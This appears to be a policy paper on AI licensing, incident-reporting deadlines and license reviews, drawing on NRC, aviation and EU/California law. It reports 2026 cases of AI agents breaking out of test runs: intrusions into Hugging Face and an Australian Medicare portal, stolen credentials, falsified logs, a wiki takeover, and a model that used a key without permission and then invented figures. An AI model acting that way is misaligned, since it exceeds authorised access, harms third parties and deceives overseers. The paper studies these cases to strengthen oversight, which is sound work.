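| Probable | The timing fits and other explanations are unlikely | Logs match the attack, and other sources of help are unlikely to explain it |
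| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could explain the reaction | The model gave relevant help, but the attacker might have managed without it |
| Unlikely | The timing is wrong or another explanation is better | The help was irrelevant, or came after the attack |
| Cannot assess | Information is missing or contradictory | There are no usable logs, as with many open-weight models |

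On the public evidence, ChatGPT's help in Tumbler Ridge seems to rate "possible". A strict assessor would also choose "possible" for GTG-1002, because it is unknown whether the group could have managed the intrusions without Claude, even though Claude's part in them is close to certain. An authority could fix this weakness in the scale by grading the model's contribution and the attacker's alternatives separately.

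Drug assessors also have better evidence. They can often see whether a patient recovers after stopping the drug, and they may have thousands of similar cases. An attack happens once, and the attacker may have tried to hide their methods. Even in medicine, trained assessors often grade the same case differently, so a grade should inform the authority's decision about a license but not settle it.

### Should the standard of proof rise?

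The case for a rising standard of proof is that mistakes do more damage at each stage. An unnecessary report takes up some of a developer's staff time, an unnecessary review leaves it in uncertainty for months, and a mistaken revocation could destroy the company. A reasonable suspicion should therefore be enough for a report, and credible evidence of a material contribution enough for a review. The authority should have to prove that a model caused harm, at least on the balance of probabilities, before imposing a sanction on that ground.

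A single low standard would let the authority revoke a license on suspicion. Developers would have reason to keep fewer logs and report less, and a hostile user could endanger a license by mentioning a chatbot in a confession. A single high standard would delay reports until the investigation was over, possibly for many months. Nine months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, lawyers were still arguing over which country should hear the evidence.

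A high standard for reviews would also hide patterns that a review could find by considering cases together. Suppose ten attackers succeed with help from the same model, and the probability that the model caused the harm is 37.5% in each case. An authority judging each case separately would find every time that the model probably didn't cause the harm. But if the cases are independent, the chance that it caused the harm in at least one is 1 − 0.625^10, or about 99%, and the expected number of cases in which it did is almost four.

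Developers could reasonably object that a review is itself a penalty, because customers and investors may leave before it ends. This is a reason to keep reviews short and, where possible, confidential. It is a weaker reason to require proof that the model caused the harm before a review begins, since the authority often needs the review to get the evidence.

SB 53's whistleblower rules already use a standard of proof that rises in stages. An employee who alleges retaliation can get a temporary court order by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. To win the case, the employee must show that a protected disclosure was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

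This shift in the burden would suit a license review, because the developer holds the logs. A clause might read:

> The authority must open a review if credible evidence indicates that a licensee's model materially contributed to a listed harm. The licensee may rebut this with clear and convincing evidence that the harm would have happened without help from any AI model.

The words "any AI model" prevent the two developers in the water company example from each citing the other's chatbot as a defense. The clause would sometimes be hard on a developer, particularly if the attacker is dead and the witnesses are abroad. That seems acceptable for a review but not for a revocation, where the authority should have to prove its case.

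Even with a high standard at the last stage, the authority could still sanction a developer for breaking a license condition, such as a duty to refer credible threats to the police. It would then have to prove what the developer knew and did, which the developer's internal records could show. It would not have to prove that a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

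## Getting incidents reported: deadlines, duties and incentives

An authority can't apply these triggers to an event it doesn't know about. Reporting rules put the main duty on the developer because it holds the logs. A drafter has to set a deadline and decide which event it runs from. It is harder to get a company to report something that may lead it to lose its license.

### Existing deadlines

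Deadlines for a first report range from one hour to 15 days.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, first report | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU Code of Practice, final report | 60 days, with updates at least every four weeks until then | The developer resolves the incident |
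| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The provider becomes aware of the serious incident, but it must report sooner if it has already found a likely causal link |
| SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the critical safety incident |
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
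| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
| NRC, by telephone | 1 hour for a declared emergency, 4 or 8 hours for most other reportable events | The declaration, or the event |
| NRC, written report | 60 days | The operator discovers the event |
| DORA, first notice | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of the incident | The firm classifies the incident as major |
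| DORA, later reports | 72 hours for an intermediate report, then one month for a final one | The previous report |

The table leaves out Illinois's SB 315. That law's similarity to SB 53 is a poor guide to its reporting deadline, because New York's law is also similar to SB 53 but gives developers only a fifth as long to report.

Small differences in when a reporting deadline starts to run can matter. OpenAI knew by July 17 that someone had broken into Hugging Face, but did not connect the break-in with its own agents until July 20. The Code's deadline would run from July 20. A deadline that ran from when the developer learned of the break-in would have started three days earlier, before OpenAI had any reason to think it should report.

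Under DORA, a firm partly controls when its reporting deadline starts. If a bank takes a week to decide that an incident was major, it has four hours from that decision to report it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also starting the countdown once a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A license rule should include similar wording, because a developer that fears a review has a reason to delay deciding whether an incident occurred.

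SB 53 lets the developer send its urgent report to the police or another suitable agency, so the state office that handles incident reports might not learn of the incident until the 15-day deadline.

### The Medicare portal and three possible clocks

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

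Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dates the access to June 18. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it early on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in California. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing earlier runs and discovered the access. Its security team had recorded it by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, which Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes was 84 days after the access.

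The next table shows when a report would have been due under deadlines of 72 hours, five days and 15 days. These dates are hypothetical. SB 53, for example, would not have required a report, because the access injured nobody.

| Start of the clock | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 18, when the model got in | June 21 | June 23 | July 3 |
| June 25, when OpenAI should have known, if its license required it to check logs within a week | June 28 | June 30 | July 10 |
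| July 20, when OpenAI should have known, if learning about Hugging Face was enough warning | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |
| August 12, when OpenAI had recorded the access | August 15 | August 17 | August 27 |

OpenAI's email missed all of these dates, the latest of them by two weeks.

A deadline that runs from the date of the incident is the strictest, but a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about. A developer that found an old incident would also have missed the deadline already, and might keep quiet as a result.

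A deadline that runs from discovery is fairer, but it gives developers a reason to search slowly. With a 15-day limit, OpenAI could have complied by reporting on August 27, 70 days after its model entered the portal.

The middle option starts the clock when the developer should have known, a date the parties could dispute. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents before the July attack, which would support an early date. OpenAI could answer that about three weeks was a reasonable time for its review, which according to Information Age covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Both arguments have some force, and a court might need months to choose between them.

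A license could avoid most of this dispute by setting a deadline for the developer to check each run's logs for unauthorized outside connections. The reporting period would start when any employee or contractor learned of the event or when the check was due, whichever came first. Counting any employee's knowledge matters because colleagues who had seen the agents' message board in May did not tell the leaders who handled the July 5 response.

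A report sent promptly can still be read late. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19. A license should name a single recipient that has staff on duty at all hours, and make that office responsible for alerting the victim and other agencies.

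The email also seems to have been wrong in stating that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials. IT-Online's summary of the company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. First reports will often contain such errors, so the developer should have to correct them. SB 53 allows corrections but doesn't require them. OpenAI apologized on September 28 and accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

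### The 27 public incidents and the 80 others were told about

According to IBTimes UK, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by November 16, when the state sued, but had told investigators about more than 80.

The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a reporting rule. SB 53 requires reports to the state, not to the public, and many of these events would have fallen below its threshold. OpenAI itself also gave investigators the larger number. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the other 53 or more were trivial, and an authority deciding on a license would need to know.

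OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major labs have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In a fuller version of the statement, reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he pointed out that OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organizations. These disclosures made the Hugging Face attack unusually well documented, but they don't explain why so many other cases remained private. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after the fact, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

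### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, roughly, behavior that departs from a model's instructions, goals or safety limits. ANI's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

The framework covers much more than the laws do. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI crea un marco para informar conductas desalineadas de sus modelos* (2026), its criteria include unauthorized actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight, and failed safeguards, even if no one is hurt and whether these occur in training, testing or released products.

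Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- cases that are ready to disclose, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days;
- complex cases, including those that may require notifying someone outside the company, which have no fixed timetable.

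The cases that matter most for a license are therefore the ones with no deadline. OpenAI has acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The delay has some justification, since early publication could reveal a weakness that the victim hasn't yet repaired. Australian officials wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the portal without their agreement. But the risk of publishing early doesn't justify delaying a confidential report to an authority, so a license should set separate deadlines for telling the authority and telling the public.

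OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one case, an internal model searched public code repositories for exposed credentials, used a key without permission, and then invented the figures it had failed to find. The reports did not include the Medicare case, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks. Tom's Hardware suggests the case was missing because the six reports came from the faster tracks.

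The company also decides what qualifies. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company chose not to disclose its agents' takeover of the German wiki, later explaining that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. The second reason is a poor one for a licensing authority, because repetition may be the best evidence that a fix has failed.

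OpenAI has also argued that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that the company had signed the EU Code, which sets fixed deadlines. Both claims are partly right, since the Code's deadlines are clear but much of the behavior in OpenAI's framework would not count as a serious incident.

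### When a report could cost a license

A developer that expects a report to lead to a review has a reason to hide the incident. Suppose a review would cost it $40 million in delays and lost customers, and there is a 25% chance that an incident it hides will come out anyway. Let R be the cost of the review, p the chance of exposure, and F the fine for hiding the incident. If the developer considers only money, it will report when

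> p × (R + F) > R, or F > R × (1 − p) / p

With these numbers, the fine would have to exceed $120 million. SB 53's civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

A larger fine for concealment would not give developers a reason to look for incidents. A developer that never checks its logs has hidden nothing, so it can't be liable for concealment. It faces only the 25% chance of a review, an expected cost of $10 million. If it looks and finds an incident, it must either report it, at a cost of $40 million, or hide it and risk the fine as well as the review. On these assumptions, not looking is always the cheapest choice, however large the fine.

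Real developers have other reasons to look. They want to protect their own systems and avoid hurting people, and OpenAI did search its old runs after the July attack. But the calculation suggests what the rule has to change:

- The authority could punish a failure to monitor, even when no incident comes to light.
- It could make a review cheaper for developers that report promptly. If the cost fell below $10 million, looking and reporting would be cheaper than not looking, apart from the cost of the monitoring itself.
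- It could make exposure more likely. At a 75% chance of exposure, the necessary fine falls from $120 million to about $13 million.

### Immunity in aviation and credit in nuclear power

US aviation regulators try to make reporting safe for individuals. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot inadvertently broke a rule and reported it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will normally impose no penalty, even if it learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

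The NRC requires operators to report reportable events whatever the consequences, but rewards them for finding their own faults. It still examines the events, but it often issues no formal citation for a minor violation that the operator found and corrected itself. For more serious violations, it can reduce or waive the fine if the operator identified the problem and acted promptly.

It is not well established how far immunity or credit raises reporting rates. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that FAA systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Few pilots fear punishment for such a collision, so the figure shows how complete reporting can be when the reporter has little to lose. It is weak evidence about incidents that could end a career. In the nuclear industry, operators had reported nine of the ten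 accident precursors for 2024 in writing, but ten events are too few to give a reliable rate. Neither figure separates the effect of immunity or credit from that of other rules.

Aviation's model would be hard to apply to the licensee itself. There are many thousands of pilots but perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a report about hundreds of agents taking over a package service would reveal which developer it came from even if the name were removed. Immunity could also let a company keep running unsafe models as long as it reported incidents on time.

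The NRC's model fits better, provided the license separates punishment from protection. A clause might read:

> If a licensee discovers an event itself and reports it on time, the authority must reduce or waive any fine for that event. The authority may still review the license and restrict the licensee's work as far as public safety requires.

This still gives developers a reason to hide the worst incidents, because they may fear the restrictions more than the fine. The aviation approach could help if it protected individual employees, who often gain less than their employer from silence. They could report near misses confidentially to a body outside the licensing authority, and that body would look for patterns across developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* similarly suggests separate systems for learning and for accountability.

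### Reports from victims, researchers and staff

An authority is more likely to learn what a developer left out if it hears from several kinds of people. Victims are an obvious but unreliable source. Hugging Face detected its intruder before OpenAI did, but Services Australia apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it. The Australian inquiry will also examine why government systems missed the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

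Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Independent researchers can see only what an agent leaves in public, such as edits to a wiki. Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more, but their contracts may limit what they can disclose. A license should let these evaluators report directly to the authority, and should override any confidentiality agreement that forbids it.

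SB 53 requires the state to maintain a channel through which developers and members of the public can report a critical safety incident. The state must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A victim may be unable to supply the last two. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it did not know whose model was responsible or whether the developer was testing it internally. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A license rule should require at least a brief review of both, and allow reports from victims who know only what happened to their own systems.

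Employees are probably the best source of incident reports, because they see incidents that outsiders never learn about. OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag a case, but disagreements go to the company's safety advisory group and then to its leadership, which has the most to lose from a disclosure. According to NPR, California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

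SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The on-call engineers who advised in June that an ExploitGym run didn't need to stop might not qualify if their job was to keep the computers running. A license should protect anyone who reports in good faith, including contractors, even if the event turns out not to meet the reporting threshold. Some reports will come from people with a grudge, but the authority can check those against the logs.

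### Making silence detectable

Under most incident rules, an authority that receives no report can't tell whether nothing happened, nobody noticed, or the developer kept quiet. The simplest remedy is to require a report every month, even when there are no incidents. A senior executive would sign a statement of how many agent runs the developer conducted, how many security alerts those runs raised, how many alerts staff closed without investigating, and how many losses of control they found. A missing statement would be obvious the day after it was due. Falsely reporting zero incidents would be a violation, which the authority could prove from the logs without showing that anyone was hurt.

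This works only if the logs are preserved and agents cannot falsify them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified logs in July. The developer should therefore copy its network records to storage that neither the agents nor the research team can alter, keep the copy for a fixed period, and let inspectors compare a random sample of runs with the monthly statements.

An authority can also estimate how many incidents it is missing by comparing independent sources. Suppose a developer reports 40 losses of control in a year. Victims and researchers report 12, of which four are among the developer's 40. The developer has reported a third of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, the total would be about

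> 40 × 12 / 4 = 120.

The estimate is rough. It would fall to 80 if the two lists shared six incidents instead of four. Outsiders also mostly see agents that reach outside systems, and a developer may be better or worse at catching those than escapes within its own network. But an estimate of 120 incidents against 40 reports would be a good reason to send inspectors.

The authority could stage escapes to test whether developers report incidents that outsiders can't see. An approved evaluator would open a harmless gap in a test environment, without telling the monitoring staff, and have an agent connect through it to a server that the authority controls. If the developer reported only 12 of 20 such connections within the deadline, the authority would know that the developer's monitoring or reporting was failing, even if every monthly statement had been honest.

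Publishing some of the results would help outsiders check whether developers report incidents. From January 2027, California must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so a researcher who knows of an incident can't tell whether the developer reported it. The authority could instead publish the number of incidents each licensee reports every month, and confirm to a victim whether it has a report on a particular event. The Canary Institute's concern about reports of escapes suggests that a public count would put some pressure on developers to keep the number low. The authority should therefore publish the results of the staged escapes beside the count.

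## Moving from a report to a license review

An authority that receives a report has to decide how serious the event was, what caused it, and whether the developer is to blame. It needs those answers before it can sensibly consider whether the license should stand. The NRC has a written procedure for each of these decisions. Current AI law gives authorities some powers to investigate and impose fines, but it doesn't specify which reports should lead them to use those powers.

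### From a phone call to an inspection team

When a reactor operator reports an event, NRC inspectors collect the facts and judge whether it needs a dedicated team. They also check the operator's later written report for accuracy, as the NRC's inspection procedure requires. Management Directive 8.3, the agency's policy on investigating incidents, provides for three kinds of team. A special inspection team is the smallest response, an augmented inspection team is larger, and an incident investigation team is for the most serious events.

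The NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) explains how staff choose among them. Staff begin with eight screening criteria, which include the loss of a safety function, repeated failures of safety equipment, and doubts about how well the operator runs the plant. An event that meets any one criterion gets a risk estimate.

The estimate is a conditional core damage probability, which the precursor program also uses, but analysts have to produce it quickly and from incomplete facts. Below 1 in a million, the NRC normally sends no extra staff. Above 1 in 1,000, the guidance recommends an incident investigation team. Between those values, the recommended response increases with each tenfold rise in probability, and the ranges overlap so that managers can allow for an uncertain estimate. From 1 in 100,000 upward, the regional office has to involve headquarters.

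When nobody can quantify the risk, staff use fixed criteria instead, and meeting one is enough for them to consider sending a team. An AI authority would have to rely on such criteria most of the time, because it has no agreed risk model. One criterion for the largest team is that the circumstances were "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood". The attack on Hugging Face would easily have met that criterion. Such vague wording would be a poor trigger for a license review, but it is reasonable for an inspection, which mainly establishes what happened.

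### From a finding to an order

The risk estimate measures how dangerous an event was, whether or not the operator was at fault. If inspectors find the operator at fault, the NRC grades that failing separately, by how much it raised the yearly risk of core damage.

| Grade | Added risk of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
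| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose an operator neglects a pump and it breaks, raising the risk of core damage from 2 in 100,000 a year to 10 in 100,000. If the pump stays broken for three months, the added risk is a quarter of the yearly increase, or 2 in 100,000, and the finding is yellow. The NRC uses a stricter scale for large early releases of radiation, and it grades some failings, such as those in emergency planning, without probabilities.

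Grades and the performance figures that operators submit then accumulate in a table called the Action Matrix. The table has five columns. A plant in a higher-numbered column gets more inspection and attention from more senior officials, and a plant in the fifth is not allowed to operate. Roughly, one or two white results put a plant in the second column, three white or one yellow in the third, and one red in the fourth.

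For plants in the fourth column, the NRC's options include a demand for information under section 50.54(f) of its rules, which is the closest thing in US nuclear law to opening a license review. The operator must answer in writing and under oath so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the license. The NRC can then order any of these actions. The operator can usually ask for a hearing before the order takes effect, but the NRC can make it effective immediately if public safety requires this or if the violation was willful. The agency can demand information or issue an order without waiting for a plant to move to a worse column of the matrix.

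These thresholds may change, because the NRC's pending overhaul of its rules covers oversight as well as licensing. It is unclear whether the agency had already changed any of the bands by late 2026.

### Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel head of the reactor vessel, according to an NRC fact sheet. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded the steel. Only a stainless steel lining about 3/8 of an inch thick remained there, and it was not designed to hold the pressure. If it had failed, the reactor would have lost coolant and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems, according to another NRC account.

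Nobody was hurt, so a harm-based definition would have missed the event. The NRC eventually gave it a precursor score of 0.006, or about 1 in 170. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* reports that NRC official Martin Virgilio agreed that the hole had threatened the public but believed the safety systems would have averted a disaster if they had worked properly.

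Most of the dates below come from NRC's *EA-05-071* (2005), the letter in which the agency proposed its fines.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 16, 2002 | The plant shut down |
| March 5, 2002 | Workers found the hole |
| May 3, 2002 | An augmented inspection team reported its results |
| October 2, 2002 | A follow-up inspection listed ten apparent violations |
| February 25, 2003 | The NRC proposed a red grade |
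| May 29, 2003 | The NRC made the grade final, after the operator chose not to contest it |
| March 8, 2004 | The NRC agreed that the plant could restart |
| March 14, 2005 | The NRC completed its precursor analysis |
| April 21, 2005 | The NRC proposed fines of $5.45 million |

The grade took almost 15 months and the final score took three years. On the current scale, a score of 0.006 would point to an incident investigation team, but in 2002, long before it had the final score, the NRC sent the next smaller type of team. The reactor was already shut down, so the delay did not put the public at risk. The NRC had quickly issued a letter recording six commitments that the operator had to meet before restarting. The reactor stayed shut for just over two years without the NRC suspending its license. The NRC modified the license by order in 2004, and NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*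 lists that order among the case documents.

The NRC fined the operator, FENOC, $5 million for running the plant with a leak that its license prohibited, and $450,000 for four willful violations, including inaccurate records and inaccurate answers to the agency. The legal maximum for the leak alone was about $75 million, but the NRC wanted to deter rather than punish, and it considered how much the long shutdown had already cost. FENOC paid the fines in full, and paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department.

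Warning signs had appeared by the spring of 2000. Staff saw heavy deposits of boric acid on the reactor head, which suggested a leak, and closed at least three internal reports about the deposits without finding the source. They restarted the plant after a limited cleaning but recorded that they had cleaned and inspected the entire head. In 2001, the NRC asked operators about cracks in the nozzles and recommended that some plants shut down by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's incomplete and inaccurate answers helped it keep running into the following February. The NRC says it would have acted immediately to shut the plant down if it had known about the leak.

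The license already prohibited any leak of this kind, so a stricter definition would not have helped much. The operator never acknowledged that the deposits meant there was a leak. OpenAI's staff were in a somewhat similar position in May and June 2026, when they had seen the agents' message board and an alert about administrator credentials, but nobody had put the two together. An AI license could deal with this by making an unexplained warning reportable in itself:

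> The licensee must report any alert that a model may have left its boundary if staff have not established the cause within seven days, even if they have closed the alert.

Davis-Besse also shows the risk of relying on written answers. The NRC asked roughly the right question in 2001, but it needed someone to look at the reactor head. An AI authority should be able to inspect logs and test environments itself.

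### What a report leads to in the EU

The European Commission can now take steps similar to each one in the nuclear route except the grading. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it request documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model and its source code. *Article 93* lets it ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also make a developer's offer to address a systemic risk legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

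Article 93 sets a stricter condition for asking a developer to reduce a risk than for a recall, even though a recall is much more drastic. Before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. A recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

Fines for failings such as inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

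The Commission began using its powers in August 2026, sending its first formal requests on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. On November 6, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

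That was about 15 weeks after the Commission confirmed receiving OpenAI's report on Hugging Face. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that companies had been filing incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said information requests always come first and formal investigations are also possible.

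The Commission's caution is understandable, since its powers were only three months old and the law on testing is unsettled. But a license review would be too slow if the authority took 15 weeks to ask how many incidents there had been. The authority should require that number in every first report.

### What California can do

SB 53 has a much shorter list of consequences. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek, in court. Large developers can face it if they

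- fail to publish or send a required document;
- make a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- fail to report a critical safety incident;
- break their own published safety framework.

The list does not include losing control of a model or breaking into another company. The section also authorizes only monetary remedies, not orders to stop testing or withdraw a model.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under two older and more general laws. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the first law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading claims about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that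 the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

California seeks injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the suit as an effort to force OpenAI to change its business practices. OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards.

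The fines could be trivial. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the fines would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. A court might instead count one violation for each customer OpenAI misled, and the total would be far larger. Either way, the injunction and the profits probably matter more than the fines.

SB 53 is absent from the title page even though its maximum penalty is 400 times as high per violation. The simplest explanation is that it doesn't cover most of what California is complaining about. The state office that handles incident reports had already concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, and SB 53's penalty section doesn't cover the attack itself. The two older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. OpenAI's proposals support this reading of SB 53.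 According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the act to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

This is only an inference, and it does not establish why the state chose these laws. SB 53 may still be relevant to the case. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public. Breaking the policies could violate SB 53 if they were part of OpenAI's published framework, and misleading the public could violate it if the act prohibits the kind of statements OpenAI made. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could in principle use a violation of SB 53 to support its claim under that law.

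The lawsuit is most useful to a drafter as an example of how much an authority has to do when it has no power to review a license. California had to investigate by subpoena, sue four months after the attack, and ask a judge for changes that a licensing authority could have imposed as license conditions. But going to court gives OpenAI an independent decision-maker and a full chance to defend itself, and a license review should preserve both.

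### Powers to stop a model

Federal proposals would let the government stop a model more directly, but they differ on who decides and how much danger is required.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce | There is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
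| Sanders–Casar bill | The federal government, by refusing or withdrawing an authorization | Advanced development would stop until a new agency had rules in place; the grounds for withdrawing an authorization are unclear |

Judging by its name, the AI Kill Switch Act appears to give the government a power to shut models down, so it also belongs in this comparison. If the Act's exclusion for structured testing limits that power, the government might be unable to shut down a run like ExploitGym, where a shutdown would have been most useful.

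Suppose officials had learned on July 10 that OpenAI's agents were sharing stolen Hugging Face credentials. A break-in was imminent, but a catastrophe probably was not. The powers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would therefore have been hard to use unless the government could show that the agents might soon do damage on a much larger scale. The Sanders–Casar pause might have prevented the test, if the research model was advanced enough to be covered, but it would also have stopped much work that endangered nobody.

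Anthropic's draft has the advantage that an official couldn't close down a company's main product for political reasons or in a panic. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so evidence is a bigger difficulty than speed. The government would have to use logs held by the developer to show the judge that a disaster was foreseeable, and in July the agents went from a foothold to administrator-level access in under 13 hours.

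The standard should depend on what the government wants to stop. A three-day pause in one test does the developer little harm, so a failed safeguard should be enough to justify it. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use could do serious harm by itself, so involving a judge and setting a high standard make more sense. The three proposals in the table mainly cover large measures like this, and a license could provide for the small ones.

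### A sequence for AI licenses

An AI authority could adapt the nuclear route in five steps. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | A duty officer at the authority | A report from anyone that gives reasonable grounds for suspicion | 24 hours |
| Inspect | The chief inspector | Logs, staff interviews, access to the model, and a replay of the event where possible | Inspectors on site within 3 days, findings within 30 |
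| Grade | A technical panel whose members took no part in the inspection | The findings, the developer's reply, and records of which safeguards had worked in earlier tests | 30 days |
| Open the review | Nobody; the statute opens it automatically | Credible evidence of a listed event, or grades that reach the limit | Same day |
| Decide | A licensing board, with an appeal to a court | Proof on the balance of probabilities for any sanction | 90 days |

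The panel could grade the developer on the three-level scale based on how many working safeguards remained, but count only the protection lost through the developer's own failings. Suppose an agent escapes through a flaw in a supplier's software that nobody knew about, and the developer's monitoring stops it in five minutes. The developer would get a low grade, even though the event might have come fairly close to disaster. If the developer had ignored two earlier alerts about the same software, it would get a higher grade. One top-level grade, or three middle-level grades within a year, would open a review.

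Thefts of model weights and intrusions into other people's systems would trigger a license review without first being graded. The inspection would continue during the review and provide the evidence for it.

Some automatically opened reviews will turn out to be pointless. But if officials can decline to open a review, an authority that depends on a few large companies for information and staff may find it easy to do so. A reasonable compromise is to let the board close a review early if it publishes its reasons.

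The board could leave the license alone, add conditions, suspend it or revoke it. The NRC added conditions after Davis-Besse, and that also seems the most likely result for most AI incidents. For example, the board could let a developer keep selling its current models but require approval before it runs agents without their usual safeguards. The developer should get a hearing before any sanction, except in an emergency. An emergency suspension could expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it.

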